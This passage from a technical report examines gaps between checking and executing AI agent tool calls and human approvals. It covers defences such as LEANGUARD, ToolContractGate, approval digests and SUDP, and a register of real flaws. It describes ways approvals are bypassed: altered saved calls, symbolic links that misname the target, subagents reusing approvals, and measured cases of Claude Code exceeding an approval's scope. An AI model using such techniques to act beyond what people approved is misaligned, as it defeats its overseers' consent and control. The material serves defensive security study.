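This works only if both programs lock the same row. Locking the supplier's row stops edits to that row, but it wouldn't stop someone from adding Norvik AS to a separate list of blocked suppliers. Any program that edits that list would have to lock the supplier's row too.

PostgreSQL can also detect such conflicts at its strictest isolation level, `SERIALIZABLE`. It aborts one of the conflicting transactions, and the harness has to rerun it, including the check. In the scripted tests, PostgreSQL aborted a transaction every time the other program changed the row.

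The transaction should start only when the tool call is dispatched. If it started when the model first read the supplier's record, it would keep the record locked while the model generates its output or a person decides, and nobody could edit it for minutes or hours.

### File handles instead of names

For files, the equivalent is the repair from the Unix example, which is to open the file once, check the open file and use the same handle for the operation. Suppose the agent wants to upload an invoice, and the rule allows only files that belong to the accounting user:

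```python
fd = os.open(path, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_NOFOLLOW)
with os.fdopen(fd, "rb") as file:
    if os.fstat(fd).st_uid != ACCOUNTING_USER:
        raise Refused("wrong owner")
    upload(file.read())
```

`os.fstat` examines the file that is already open. Calling `os.stat(path)` and then opening `path` resolves the name twice, so a symbolic link replaced between the two calls can defeat a coding assistant's path check. On Unix systems, opening a file with `O_NOFOLLOW` fails if the last part of the path is a symbolic link, but links in earlier parts are still followed. If the rule concerns the file's location, the program can open the permitted directory first and resolve the rest of the path from there. Recent versions of Linux can refuse any path that leaves that directory.

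When a tool creates a file, the operating system can combine the check with the action. Python's `open(path, "x")` creates the file only if the name is free and fails otherwise. Checking with `os.path.exists` first would leave a gap between the check and the file's creation.

A file handle keeps the program on the same file, but another program can still change that file's contents. If a guardrail has checked the contents, the harness has to send the same bytes that the guardrail checked.

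### Checks inside the tool

Some facts can't stay fixed until the call runs, such as whether a flight has departed. The tool then has to check them at the moment it acts. An airline's cancellation tool could do so in one statement:

```sql
UPDATE bookings
SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = 52 AND departure > now();
```

This works because the airline's system both stores the departure time and carries out the cancellation. A tool that reads the departure time from one service and then cancels through another still has a gap between the check and the cancellation, but now the gap is in the tool's own code.

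Permission is often one of these outside facts, and a different service often controls it. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, a program asked an authorization service for permission and then wrote to the database. When someone withdrew the permission between the two steps, the write still went through, which made 9.1% of all decisions in the test unsafe.

A version check on the record doesn't detect changes to facts outside it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a software deployment that loses its only approval. The program and its destination are unchanged, so the version check passes and the service deploys the program. In the paper's experiment, coding agents fixed bugs and published the changes. A service that checked only the state of the code published all twelve changes whose approval the owner had revoked, while one that also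 checked approval as part of the publication step published none of them.

Checking each fact separately can also fail. Suppose a manager approves a change to a ticket at version 7, and the ticket then moves to version 8. A second manager approves the change at version 8 but later revokes that approval. If a harness separately checks whether a valid approval exists and whether someone has approved version 8, both checks pass, even though no valid approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires all the evidence to belong to the same approval. If the approval and the data belong to different services, the approval service can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the data service uses up as part of the write.

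*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes harmless changes in permissions from harmful ones. Its design compares what the authorization permits at the check with what it permits at execution, and allows the authorization object's internal identifier to change in between. The call could still run if an approval service replaced a permission with an equivalent one.

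### When a service offers no conditional operation

Many services that agents use have no version numbers, locks or transactions, but an ordinary field in the request can sometimes serve as the condition. An agent that should buy shares only below 600 dollars can place a limit order, which the exchange won't fill above its limit price. Some booking services similarly let customers send the price they expect. Such a field is worth looking for before writing any other protection.

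If all the programs that change the data belong to the same company, they can share a queue or a lock outside the service. Neither stops someone from editing the record through the service's own website.

Another option is to start with a step that is easy to undo. The payment tool could schedule the payment for the next morning, read the supplier's record again in the evening and cancel the payment if the account number had changed. It would miss any edit made after that second reading, but the company would catch most edits before the money left. An agent can likewise move a file to a recycling bin before deleting it, or save an email as a draft before sending it.

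If none of this is possible, the harness should read the facts again right before the call and verify the result afterwards. That is adequate when changes are rare, accidental and reversible, but not when an irreversible action depends on data an attacker controls. In that case, the harness should refuse the call and leave the action to a person who can confirm the facts another way, for example by phoning the supplier.

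Browser agents mostly have to rely on these weaker measures because no browser currently lets a program check a page and click on it in one step. Where a website has an API that supports conditional requests, the agent should use that instead. In their browser study, Jiang and colleagues propose two new browser features, one that would briefly freeze part of a page and one that would click only if a stated condition about the page still held.

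### Snapshots and reservations in LEANGUARD

*LEANGUARD* combines several of these ideas in a guardrail. The guardrail checks each call against a policy written in Lean, a language for programs with machine-checked proofs. Before it decides, it takes a snapshot of the data in the backend, the system that the tools act on. Each snapshot has a revision, which is a digest of the data that the authorization depends on. If the policy requires the user to confirm an action, the confirmation is valid only for that action and that revision. If the supplier's account number changed after the user confirmed a payment, the revision would differ and the confirmation would no longer be valid.

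After allowing a call, *LEANGUARD* records a reservation before the tool runs, and later adds whether the call succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome. This matters when a tool doesn't respond. For example, if the bank's connection drops during the payment to Norvik AS, the payment may or may not have gone through. If the harness recorded only completed payments, it would find none and might pay again. With the reservation, the payment counts as used, its 450 counts against any spending budget, and *LEANGUARD* doesn't retry it automatically.

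The evaluation used five Qwen models on customer service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for agents that must follow a company's policy. Without the guardrail, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, 14 of which broke a rule about the current state of the data. They executed no forbidden calls with the guardrail on. The share of completed tasks fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent learned only that a call had been denied. When the agent also learned why, the share fell to 70.9%, a drop that is not statistically significant.

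*LEANGUARD* reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection on DTap, an attack benchmark, from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of indirect injection from 22.3% to 3.8%. Much of this reduction came from a strict setup that granted no write permission, which also cut the success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely need to write, their success rate stayed at about 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

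These experiments measured policy violations and attacks, so they don't show what happens when another program changes the data between the snapshot and the tool's action. The reservation keeps the guardrail's own calls from interfering with each other, but it can't stop an employee from editing the supplier's record. The proof of correctness doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that the snapshot matches the real data. A developer could close the gap by having the tool send the relevant version number with the write, so that the backend rejects the write if the version has changed.

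### Tool definitions that change after review

A tool's definition is also an outside fact, because its provider can add a field such as `account` after a reviewer has approved the tool. The configuration that connects an agent to its tools can change after approval too.

*ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes a program that compares each tool call with a reviewed contract. The contract lists the tool's name and permitted versions, the required permissions, the input schema and the strongest effect the tool may have, such as reading, writing or deleting. It also contains a SHA-256 digest of the tool's OpenAPI file, a standard description of a web service's operations. The program runs ten checks on each call and returns a decision to allow it, allow it with a warning, hold it for review or block it.

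Gupta tested it on 45 constructed cases, 35 of them unsafe. It detected all 35 unsafe cases. It blocked 29, held 3 for review, and allowed 3 with a warning because the input was too large. It allowed all 10 safe cases. Checking only the input schema would have detected 8 of the unsafe cases, so detecting the other 27 required the other checks. It took 0.18 milliseconds on average.

However, the benchmark did not include a changed OpenAPI file, and switching off the digest check did not change the score. In a separate test of the check, Gupta edited a file after *ToolContractGate* had started. The program computes the digest only at startup, so its decisions stayed the same until he restarted it, when it blocked the affected calls. The check therefore has its own time-of-check to time-of-use gap, which lasts as long as the program keeps running.

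Computing the digest before every call would shorten this gap, but the harness would still have to make sure the tool runs the version that was just checked. Gupta suggests storing each version of the definition in its own unchangeable file and replacing the contract, digest and schema together.

Like a checksum of the schema, the contract can't reveal new code behind an unchanged description, so a call to a read-only tool that has started to write data passes all ten checks. A company that runs its own tools can avoid this by tying the contract to a specific build of the software. If someone else hosts the tool, the company can only test the tool's behaviour from time to time and limit what its credentials allow. *ToolContractGate* also relies on the harness for information about the call, and it skips the comparison if the tool's declared effect is missing. It only returns a decision, which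 the harness has to enforce.

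## Tying an approval to one exact call

A call that needs a person's approval can wait for days before dispatch. Suppose the invoice agent proposes its payment to Norvik AS on a Friday and the finance manager approves it on Monday. By then, the supplier's account number, the company's payment limit or the payment tool may have changed.

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building agents, pauses the run while waiting for approval, according to the blog post *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework*. If a harness saves a paused run, other software could edit the stored call during the wait.

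People also approve some calls before the agent proposes them, for example by choosing "always allow", which creates a standing rule that permits later calls. Microsoft (2026) describes a shorter-lived option in a roadmap entry for Copilot Studio, another of its products for building agents. When an agent proposes a call to a restricted tool, a person can approve that call, approve for the session, or deny it. If approving for the session covers every later call to that tool, the person has approved those calls before their arguments exist.

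### Why a flag or an identifier isn't enough

The simplest way to record a decision is to store it under the call's identifier:

```python
run = load_run("run-58")                     # Monday morning
if decisions["call-3"] == "approved":
    pay(**run["calls"]["call-3"]["args"])    # whatever is stored there now
```

The manager approved a payment of 450, but the harness stored only that she approved `call-3`. If a bug, a software update or an attacker changes the saved amount to 4,500, the lookup still succeeds and the tool pays 4,500. This code would also accept an approval of `call-3` from a different run. An "approved" flag on the whole run is even weaker, because it covers any call the model proposes after the run resumes.

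It helps if the server lets only the approver change a pending call. *Approval Laundering* mentions this strategy in its review of *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026), a paper on approvals in agent products. But this restriction doesn't protect against a bug in the harness's own code.

Storing the decision with the exact arguments prevents these substitutions. The same arguments can still have a different effect later, which the workshop paper *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls stale consent. For example, a manager may approve an email to `finance-team`, and someone may add an outside address to that list before the email goes out. The paper lists default arguments, repeated queries and changed data as other causes. It proposes EffectGuard, a program that works out the effects of risky actions without carrying them out (a dry run). A harness can remove some of these causes without a dry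 run by resolving names and defaults before it makes the call record.

### From the call record to a single use

For the payment to Norvik AS, a sound approval path has six steps:

1. Make the call record and compute its digest.
2. Produce the text that the manager sees from the record, using fixed code.
3. Store her decision with the digest, her identity, the scope (one call, in this case) and an expiry time.
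4. At dispatch, compute the digest of the actual request and compare it with the stored one.
5. Mark the approval as used in the same atomic step.
6. If anything material has changed, discard the approval and ask again.

A conditional write can do steps 4 and 5 together:

```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET used_at = now()
WHERE id = 7204
  AND decision = 'approve'
  AND record_digest = :digest_at_dispatch
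  AND used_at IS NULL
  AND expires_at > now();
```

If the database changes no rows, the harness refuses the call. Two servers that resume the same run at the same moment can't both pay, because `used_at` will be empty for only one of them. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* uses a linearizable ledger for the same protection. The ledger handles simultaneous attempts as if they had arrived one after another.

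The harness marks the approval as used before it pays. If it crashes between the two steps, it should look up the operation identifier at the bank instead of reusing the approval.

A developer has to decide in advance which changes are material. For the call itself, the developer chooses which fields go in the record, since a change to any of them produces a different digest. Facts outside the call can be preconditions, which the approver sees and the harness checks again at dispatch. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent that publishes a make-up quiz. The approver sees the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times and a hash of the questions, along with the preconditions that there have been no attempts and that the quiz is still unpublished. For the payment, suitable preconditions would be that Norvik AS still uses account 1111 and that the invoice is still unpaid.

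When the harness requests approval again, it should show what changed, for example "account number changed from 1111 to 2222 on Sunday". Otherwise, the manager might mistake the second request for a duplicate and approve it out of habit.

### Consent Integrity and the approver's screen

A matching digest shows that the tool received the recorded call, but not that the approver read a true description of it. Suppose the agent writes the approval text and describes a payment as "Norvik AS, October invoice", while the record contains a forger's account number. The approver approves the payment, the digests match, and the money goes to the forger.

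Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, addresses this with a property called Consent Integrity. It has four conditions:

- A trusted program produces the description from the action itself, without relying on the agent's account of it.
- The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data goes and what the action deletes.
- The agent can't draw over the dialog or answer it.
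- No other action can run under the approval.

The idea comes from digital signatures, where engineers ask that "what you see is what you sign". This is harder with agents because an attacker may control the component that normally writes the description, and because it is often hard to tell what a shell command will do by reading it.

A fixed template is enough for the payment if it omits nothing important. A developer can test this by looking for two records that should lead to different decisions but produce the same text. A template that shows the supplier's name without the account number fails. Any explanation from the agent should appear separately and be clearly labelled.

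Weng's prototype tries to decode hidden instructions in commands and reads any local script that a command would run. If it can't work out what an action does, it tells the approver. An approval of `bash setup.sh` should also include a digest of the script, because someone can edit the script without changing the command.

The prototype blocked all three swapped actions in its tests. Weng presents this only as a demonstration that the hash comparison works. The prototype doesn't implement the controls that would stop an agent from bypassing it or tampering with the dialog.

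### SUDP and the signed operation

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the agent can only propose an operation. The user reviews and signs it on their own device, and a separate program called the custodian uses the password or key to carry it out. Even an agent fully controlled by an attacker never holds a reusable credential.

The operation states what to do, on which target and within which limits. It also names the party that may use the approval and sets an expiry time and a number of uses. The user signs this value:

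β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

Here, H is a hash function, o is the operation in canonical form, and ‖ joins pieces of data. The label is a fixed text that marks the signature as an approval, and r is a random value that the custodian issues for one use. The custodian recomputes β from the operation it receives and checks the signature. If someone has changed the amount, H(o) changes and the signature check fails. The first attempt uses up r, even if it fails, so the custodian rejects an old approval that someone sends again.

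The random value expires within minutes, so if an approval may wait over a weekend, the custodian should issue the value when the manager opens the request.

Yu and colleagues prove their protocol's guarantees under standard cryptographic assumptions, but these also depend on how companies deploy it. The user's device has to display the whole operation. The resulting action must depend only on the signed operation, any content whose hash the operation includes, and the secret. A bank would break this condition if it filled in a currency missing from the signed operation.

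### Standing rules

A standing rule covers more than one exact call, so the harness can't store a single call's digest for it. The harness can instead store the rule's text, who granted it, which agent and session it applies to, and when it expires. At dispatch, the harness has to decide whether the rule covers the call, which is harder than checking whether two calls are equal.

For payments, a reasonable rule would be "Norvik AS, account 1111, up to 500 euros per payment and 2,000 per month, until 31 December". Without the monthly limit, an agent could split a large payment into small ones. The harness has to update the monthly total atomically, or two simultaneous payments could both pass the check and together exceed the limit.

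Rules for shell commands are less predictable. In *Approval Laundering*, Yang Wang gave Claude Code a rule approving exactly one command, `git commit -m "wip"`. Claude Code also accepted the command with `&& git status` added at the end. It refused versions that would have committed only one named file, although these did less than the approved command.

### What Wang measured in Claude Code

Wang's paper, a working draft from September 2026, tests whether Claude Code 2.1.197 stays within an approval during benign tasks, with no attacker or hidden instructions. Each scenario has a rule in the settings file and a marker that the agent should reach only by exceeding the approval. Claude Code ran without a person present, and a hook logged its tool calls.

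Claude Code's settings don't fully specify what an approval covers, so Wang had to adopt a policy. Under this policy, an approval applies only to the agent and session that received it, unless the configuration extends it. It permits the effects that its text names or that the command directly produces. A run counts as a failure if Claude Code goes beyond this without asking again, except in the scenario about descriptions, which has its own test.

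| What happened | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved test command read a file that the rule didn't name | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.9–100% |
| A rule that stood for an earlier session's approval still applied | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.9–100% |
| An approved command name led to a different program | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.9–100% |
| A subagent used the main session's approval | 18 of 19 | 94.7% | 75.4–99.1% |
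| A repository hook added a file to an approved commit | 9 of 20 | 45.0% | 25.8–65.8% |
| The command's description didn't name the file it touched | 2 of 20 | 10.0% | 2.8–30.1% |
| The agent used the shell for network access that only a web tool was allowed | 0 of 19 | 0% | 0–16.8% |

In the commit scenario, the repository had a hook that adds every changed file to a commit, which is a common convention. The developer had approved the commit command, and the hook added a file of unfinished notes. Every commit that went through included the notes, and the rate was only 45% because the other 11 runs produced no commit. In ten of those, the model tried to commit only the intended file and Claude Code refused, and in the last one the model never tried to commit.

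In eight of the nine failures, the call that ran was the same call that had been checked, and the hook was already in place when the approval was granted in the settings. The fault was a mismatch between what the developer expects the command to do and what Git does. The developer expects it to cover only the files already selected, but Git also runs the hook, so shortening the wait between approval and execution wouldn't help.

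Two of the high rates depend heavily on Wang's policy. Someone who chooses "always allow" probably expects the rule to last beyond the session, so the result for earlier sessions may reflect intended behavior. In the subagent scenario, the prompt told the main session to delegate that exact script, and many users would consider this enough permission. The subagent result still matters to a company that gives its subagents fewer rights than the main agent.

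The 0% is more reassuring, but it comes from a narrow test. Claude Code had permission to fetch pages from one website with its web tool, and it refused each attempt to reach a different address through the shell. The web tool's permission had no effect there because the shell has its own list of permitted commands. The 10% comes from an automatic search for the file's name in the description, and nobody tested whether people understood the descriptions.

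These rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Wang built each environment to make them possible. The intervals are also less certain than they look, because all 138 valid runs loaded extra plugins and a summary of a previous session and so may have influenced one another. The draft has a single author, has not been peer reviewed, and covers one harness with one model. Wang tried to repeat the study with OpenAI's Codex but failed because its non-interactive mode exposed no measurable approval of individual calls.

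### The Approval Token

Wang also built a defence called the Approval Token. It is a keyed digest (an HMAC) over seven fields:

- the person who gave the approval
- the agent's identifier
- the session's identifier
- the tool
- a hash of the arguments
- the scope
- the expiry time

For a standing rule, the arguments field contains a hash of the rule's text, since no arguments exist yet. Before each call to a covered tool, a hook looks for a rule that covers the call. It then recomputes the digest with the current agent and session and searches for a matching token. Without a match, it refuses the call.

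Wang replayed 118 recorded runs through this hook. Failures fell from 18 to 0 for subagents and from 20 to 0 for earlier sessions. They fell only from 9 to 8 for commits and stayed at 20 for the test command. The replay didn't include the scenario in which a command name led to a different program.

A subagent has its own identifier, so its digest doesn't match the main session's token. An early version of the token left out the agent and the session, and would have given the subagent and the main session the same digest. In the commit scenario, the same agent issued the approved command in the same session, so all seven fields matched even though the hook added the extra file. The token stopped only the commit with `&& git status` at the end, because Wang's hook compares commands more strictly than Claude Code does.

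The results for subagents and sessions also held in six live runs, three of each, but none of the runs completed its task. A defence that refused every delegated call would have scored just as well, and Wang hasn't tested whether the token can admit a legitimate call. The session result is weaker still, because the "earlier session" was an identifier that Wang made up and put in the token. It shows that the hook rejects a mismatch, but not that the system works across two real sessions.

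The prototype isn't ready for use either. Its key is in a file that the agent could read, and its code for live approvals creates a token without verifying that a person agreed. A token also stays valid until it expires or someone revokes it, so a payment system would need to make each token single-use.

### Predicting effects before the approval

To warn the developer about the commit, the harness would have had to examine the repository before asking for approval. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, a separate study with a similar title, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well software can predict such effects. They sorted effects into six kinds: starting processes, changing files, changing environment settings, using the network, using containers, and using tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

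One example is a command that installs the packages for Vite, a web development tool. The approval record named the command correctly, but the installation also ran a script from the project and wrote a file.

They also prove that no rule can make up for missing information. Suppose a policy allows installations that only start processes but requires another approval for those that change files. Two projects produce identical approval records, but only the second changes files. A rule that uses only the record must treat both the same way. If it allows them with probability *p*, it is correct for the first project with probability *p* and for the second with probability 1 − *p*. These can't both be 1, so the harness needs more information to decide both cases correctly.

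To see how much information helps, Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with what the approved calls did. Forty records omitted at least one kind of effect. General knowledge about commands, such as the fact that installing packages usually writes files, reduced that number to 17. Reading the project's own files reduced it to 13.

A more demanding test used predictions made in advance. The researchers finished their prediction program and then applied it to 18 workflows from 18 projects it hadn't been developed on, half of them controls with little or no added risk. Seventeen workflows ran far enough to compare:

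| | General knowledge of the command | With the project's files |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of actual effects predicted (recall) | 77.0% | 92.6% |
| Average share of predicted effects that occurred (precision) | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Workflows with every effect right | 9 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Effects missing from the records | 10 | 3 |

This is encouraging for a small test, but the six kinds are coarse. An approval that lists "changes files" for a commit wouldn't mention the unfinished notes. Here, a harness could run the commit in an isolated copy of the repository and show the developer the resulting list of files. After approval, it could import that finished commit instead of running the command again. Git identifies a commit by a hash of its contents, so the developer's approval would apply to the result.

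### Fewer prompts without broad permissions

The main objection to exact approvals is that they cause too many prompts, and people who see too many stop reading them. Both prediction studies support this concern. Zhang and colleagues tested a policy that required another approval in 17 of 18 workflows. In 9 of the 17 workflows that ran, the command alone already showed every kind of effect that occurred.

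Weng tested his prototype on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It flagged 90.0% of them, about two thirds of these only because it couldn't inspect the command. The other 10.0% passed without a prompt. On 28,798 examples of normal use, the prototype asked for approval 95.9% of the time and marked 87.0% of the commands as impossible to inspect, mostly because the program wasn't on its list of trusted tools. Every misuse that passed without a prompt used a trusted tool, so a longer list would reduce the prompts but let more misuse pass. The normal-use examples cover thousands of rarely used programs, so a developer who mostly runs the same few commands might see fewer prompts.

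A company can reduce prompts by granting narrow rules that people can see. The finance manager's screen could offer the Norvik AS rule described earlier as a second choice below the payment. The screen should show whether the rule includes subagents and later sessions, which would settle in advance two of the questions that Wang's policy had to cover. It should also list the rules in force, with a button to revoke each one. Broad session approvals are a poor substitute because they cover arguments that nobody has seen.

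*SUDP* supports this kind of choice because each approval includes the number of times it can be used. An approval for a payment might work once, while an approval to read an inbox might work any number of times until it expires. One signature can also cover a list of operations, so the manager could review ten invoices on one screen. If one of the ten changes, the signature no longer matches the list, and she has to approve the batch again.

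Even with narrow approvals, an approver can miss what several calls do together. Suppose the manager lets the agent export the supplier list, and later lets it email a file to an outside consultant. Each request looks harmless, but together they send the suppliers' bank details out of the company. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a Cumulative Consent Ledger, which tracks where data came from and shows the approver what the pending action would complete. Here, it would show that the attachment contains the exported list. According to the paper, the ledger's monitor sharply reduced unsafe effects when it could also block execution.

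## Products reported to have the fault

Between August 2025 and September 2026, researchers and vendors reported at least ten agent products that could go beyond what a person had approved. This register groups them by kind of gap and leaves out the hook malfunctions in Cursor and Claude Code covered earlier. It lists each product's affected versions and latest reported status, though some statuses were months old by December 2026.

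### What these reports can show

Most of the reports come from researchers who chose a product, built a test environment and made the fault happen. That proves the fault occurs in released software, but it doesn't show how common the fault is, because the researchers didn't choose the products at random. For example, in *Loopjacking*, Kumar (2026) tested four products that handle approvals in different ways, including one that Kumar expected to be safe. Three failed, but this doesn't mean that three quarters of all agent products would.

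Counting the reports about each product doesn't help either. A product with many reports may have attracted more researchers, or its developers may be more willing to publish flaws. If a product has no reports, perhaps nobody has tested it for the fault.

These are also mostly laboratory results. Kumar used harmless stand-ins such as mock transfers, and a script approved each request after confirming what the product displayed. The tests show how the products handled an approval, but not whether a person would have noticed anything wrong.

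Many of the flaws have a CVE record, an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A vendor's fix is good evidence that a flaw was real, but independent confirmation is stronger because a second team has to reproduce the flaw or find it separately. OpenClaw's February 2026 flaw and the symbolic-link problem in coding assistants have been independently confirmed. The confirmation of Cursor's 2025 flaw and the August 2026 flaws comes from the vendors. The reports on Agno, LangGraph and Copilot Chat each rely on a single source.

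### Changed calls

Kumar tested whether a product would use a person's approval of one call to run a different one. In the Agno and LangGraph tests, an approver reviewed a mock transfer of 20 units to a known vendor. Another user, who had no right to approve transfers, tried to replace it with a transfer of 2,000 units to a different destination. This happened after the approval in the Agno test, and between the review and the approval in the LangGraph test. In the OpenAI test, Kumar changed the call in the saved run.

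| Product and versions | Approved call, unchanged | Changed call, using that approval | Changed call, no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agno AgentOS, seven tested releases from 2.5.6 to 3.0.9 | Ran | Ran | Refused |
| LangGraph Agent Server, 12 releases from 0.7.5 to 0.14.0, in one configuration | Ran | Ran | Refused |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.22.0 and 0.22.2 | Ran | Refused | Paused |

Kumar ran the Agno and OpenAI tests three to five times per version and got the same result each time. The tests used fixed programs in place of language models, so identical results were expected, and "five out of five" is not an estimate of a failure rate.

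AgentOS, a server for agents built with the Agno framework, checked that a run had no approvals outstanding but didn't check that the arguments still matched the approved ones. This is the weakness of putting an "approved" flag on a whole run. When Kumar added the missing comparison in an experimental wrapper, the changed transfer failed and the original still ran. Agno had no known fix as of 10 September 2026. Kumar also tried version 2.5.5 but didn't count the result, because that version ran the larger transfer without any approval, so there was no approval to misuse.

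The LangGraph result depends on the access policy. Agent Server, which runs agents built with LangGraph, lets developers write their own policy for who may do what. Kumar's policy let a user who couldn't approve transfers edit a pending one. The approver saw the correct transfer, the other user changed it, and the approver's decision then released the changed version. Under a policy that denied the edit, the original transfer ran.

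Kumar doesn't claim that the weaker policy is the default. A scan of the published packages found the relevant code in every stable release from 0.7.5 to 0.13.4, which suggests the untested releases behave the same way. All the tests kept their data in memory. Kumar couldn't test the production version, which uses PostgreSQL, because it requires a licence key. A company that uses Agent Server should check whether anyone can edit a pending call without being allowed to approve it.

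The OpenAI result shows that a harness can save and resume a run without introducing this fault. The SDK stores a fingerprint of the approved call with the saved run. When Kumar changed the saved call but kept its identifier, the SDK restored the run, detected the mismatch and stopped with an error.

This result covers ordinary approvals of single calls to function tools, but not standing approvals or an attacker who can rewrite both the fingerprint and the call.

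Kumar published the test evidence with checksums, but nobody has independently reproduced the Agno and LangGraph results.

### Different readings

According to *RCE in VSCode Copilot Chat* (ahacker1, 13 May 2026), the confirmation step for patches in Copilot Chat, the AI assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor, checked only some of the file locations that a patch could write to. ahacker1 calls this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, but in the terms used here it is a different reading, because two pieces of code interpreted the same patch differently.

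The report names no CVE number or fixed version, so it is hard to tell whether Microsoft has repaired the flaw. Two other records are easy to confuse with it:

- GCVE's *CVE-2025-62449 Microsoft Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Extension Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* lists a fix in version 0.32.5, from November 2025.
- Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260210107* lists a February 2026 flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio that has the formal time-of-check to time-of-use label. It concerns commands that run automatically in folders the user trusted earlier.

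Neither is known to be the patch flaw, so those updates may not fix it. According to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, commands and other tools may still change sensitive files even when edits to them require approval.

The case with the best evidence is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run shell commands. In versions up to 2026.2.23, the text shown for approval could leave out part of the command that ran. A researcher called tdjackey reported this, and OpenClaw fixed it in 2026.2.24. That version builds the approval text from the full command and refuses a request if the two don't match. OpenClaw's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-6RCP-VXWF-3MFP* (2026), classifies the flaw partly as an "interpretation conflict", meaning a different reading of the same command.

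Kumar reproduced the flaw in all three trials of OpenClaw 2026.2.23. In all three trials of version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw rejected the misleading request and still ran an ordinary approved command.

Similar flaws followed. In version 2026.3.1, code meant to make approvals safer rewrote some commands after approval, so a different script could run, according to OSV's *GHSA-h3rm-6x7g-882f* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-32971* (2026) describes another flaw in versions before 2026.3.11, in which the approval screen showed text extracted from a command instead of the arguments that ran. A developer can avoid both problems by displaying and executing the same call record.

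Another record may duplicate the February one. NVD's *CVE-2026-53822* (2026), in the US government's vulnerability database, states that before OpenClaw version 2026.5.18 a command's arguments could change between approval and execution. The advisory text in GitLab's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* (2026) similarly describes a command approved in one form and rebuilt in another. Kumar thinks this is the February flaw under a new number, because the May releases Kumar checked already contained the February fix. OpenClaw hasn't formally confirmed this. Until it does, 2026.5.18 is best treated as the oldest acceptable version.

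### Changed or misdescribed targets

The security company Wiz tested how six coding assistants handle symbolic links that point outside a project and published the results in *GhostApproval* on 8 July 2026. All six could be made to write to files outside the project, but they differed in what they asked the user before writing.

| Assistant | Version listed by Wiz | What the user saw | Status on 8 July 2026 |
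|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Language server before 1.69.0 | An undo option, after the write | Fixed in 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Cursor | Before 3.0 | A prompt naming the link | Fixed in 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | 1.19.6 | A prompt naming the link | Fixed on 22 May; CVE pending |
| Claude Code | 2.1.42 | A prompt naming the link | Report rejected; newer versions warn |
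| Windsurf | 1.9566 | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | Report acknowledged, no fix |
| Augment | 0.754.3 | Nothing | Report acknowledged, no fix |

Only Cursor, Antigravity and Claude Code asked for approval before writing but named the wrong file. The links were in place before the prompt appeared, so the fault was that the prompt and the write resolved the same path differently. Resolving the link first and showing the real destination would fix this. Amazon Q and Windsurf showed a prompt only after writing, and Augment showed none, so those three needed to ask before writing. Windsurf and Augment may have released fixes since July.

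The vendors' records partly confirm Wiz's account. In *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), AWS acknowledges that Amazon Q didn't validate symbolic links, and thanks Wiz. AWS offers no workaround, so users need the update, which usually installs automatically.

Cursor's description differs from Wiz's. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, Cursor tried to work out a file's real location before writing. If that failed, the check failed open: Cursor used the original path and wrote without approval. Wiz, however, saw a user accept an edit under the wrong file name. The record may describe a variant found by another team. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that Cursor's advisory credits both Wiz and Cato AI Labs.

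The Hacker News also reports that another company, Adversa AI, had published the same pattern in May. Adversa AI tested six coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Two teams therefore found the problem separately. As of July, there was no sign that anyone had used Wiz's technique in a real attack.

### The dispute over Claude Code

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report as outside Claude Code's threat model, the set of attacks the product is meant to resist. It argued that users must confirm they trust a directory before Claude Code starts there, and that this user had also approved the edit. Wiz replied that people can't give informed consent without accurate information. Claude Code had identified the real file in its visible reasoning, but the prompt showed only the link's name.

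Wiz has the better argument about the prompt. If trusting the directory were enough to permit every edit, Claude Code wouldn't have needed to show a prompt for this one. Once it does, the user's approval can cover only what the prompt describes. Weng's Consent Integrity sets the same standard.

Anthropic's argument is stronger as a warning about malicious projects in general, because a project that a user has trusted may be able to do harm in ways that an accurate prompt for file edits wouldn't prevent. But a vendor can still take responsibility for a flaw when the attack depends on misplaced trust. AWS also fixed a second Amazon Q flaw covered in its bulletin, CVE-2026-12957, which let a project run commands only after the user had trusted it.

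Wiz adds that most of the vendors, including Amazon, Cursor and Google, treated the problem as a vulnerability. This is a weaker argument, since vendors can't settle a question of design by majority. Google also owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes, although Wiz rated the flaw in Google's product as critical.

The dispute matters less for current versions. Wiz found that Claude Code 2.1.173 and later resolve links and warn the user before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic told Wiz that the warning arrived in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz submitted its report, but Wiz lists the newer version 2.1.42 as affected. The early warning may not have covered the case that Wiz tested, but neither company has explained the discrepancy. Developers who rely on the warning should confirm that it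 appears in their installed version.

### Cursor's approved configurations

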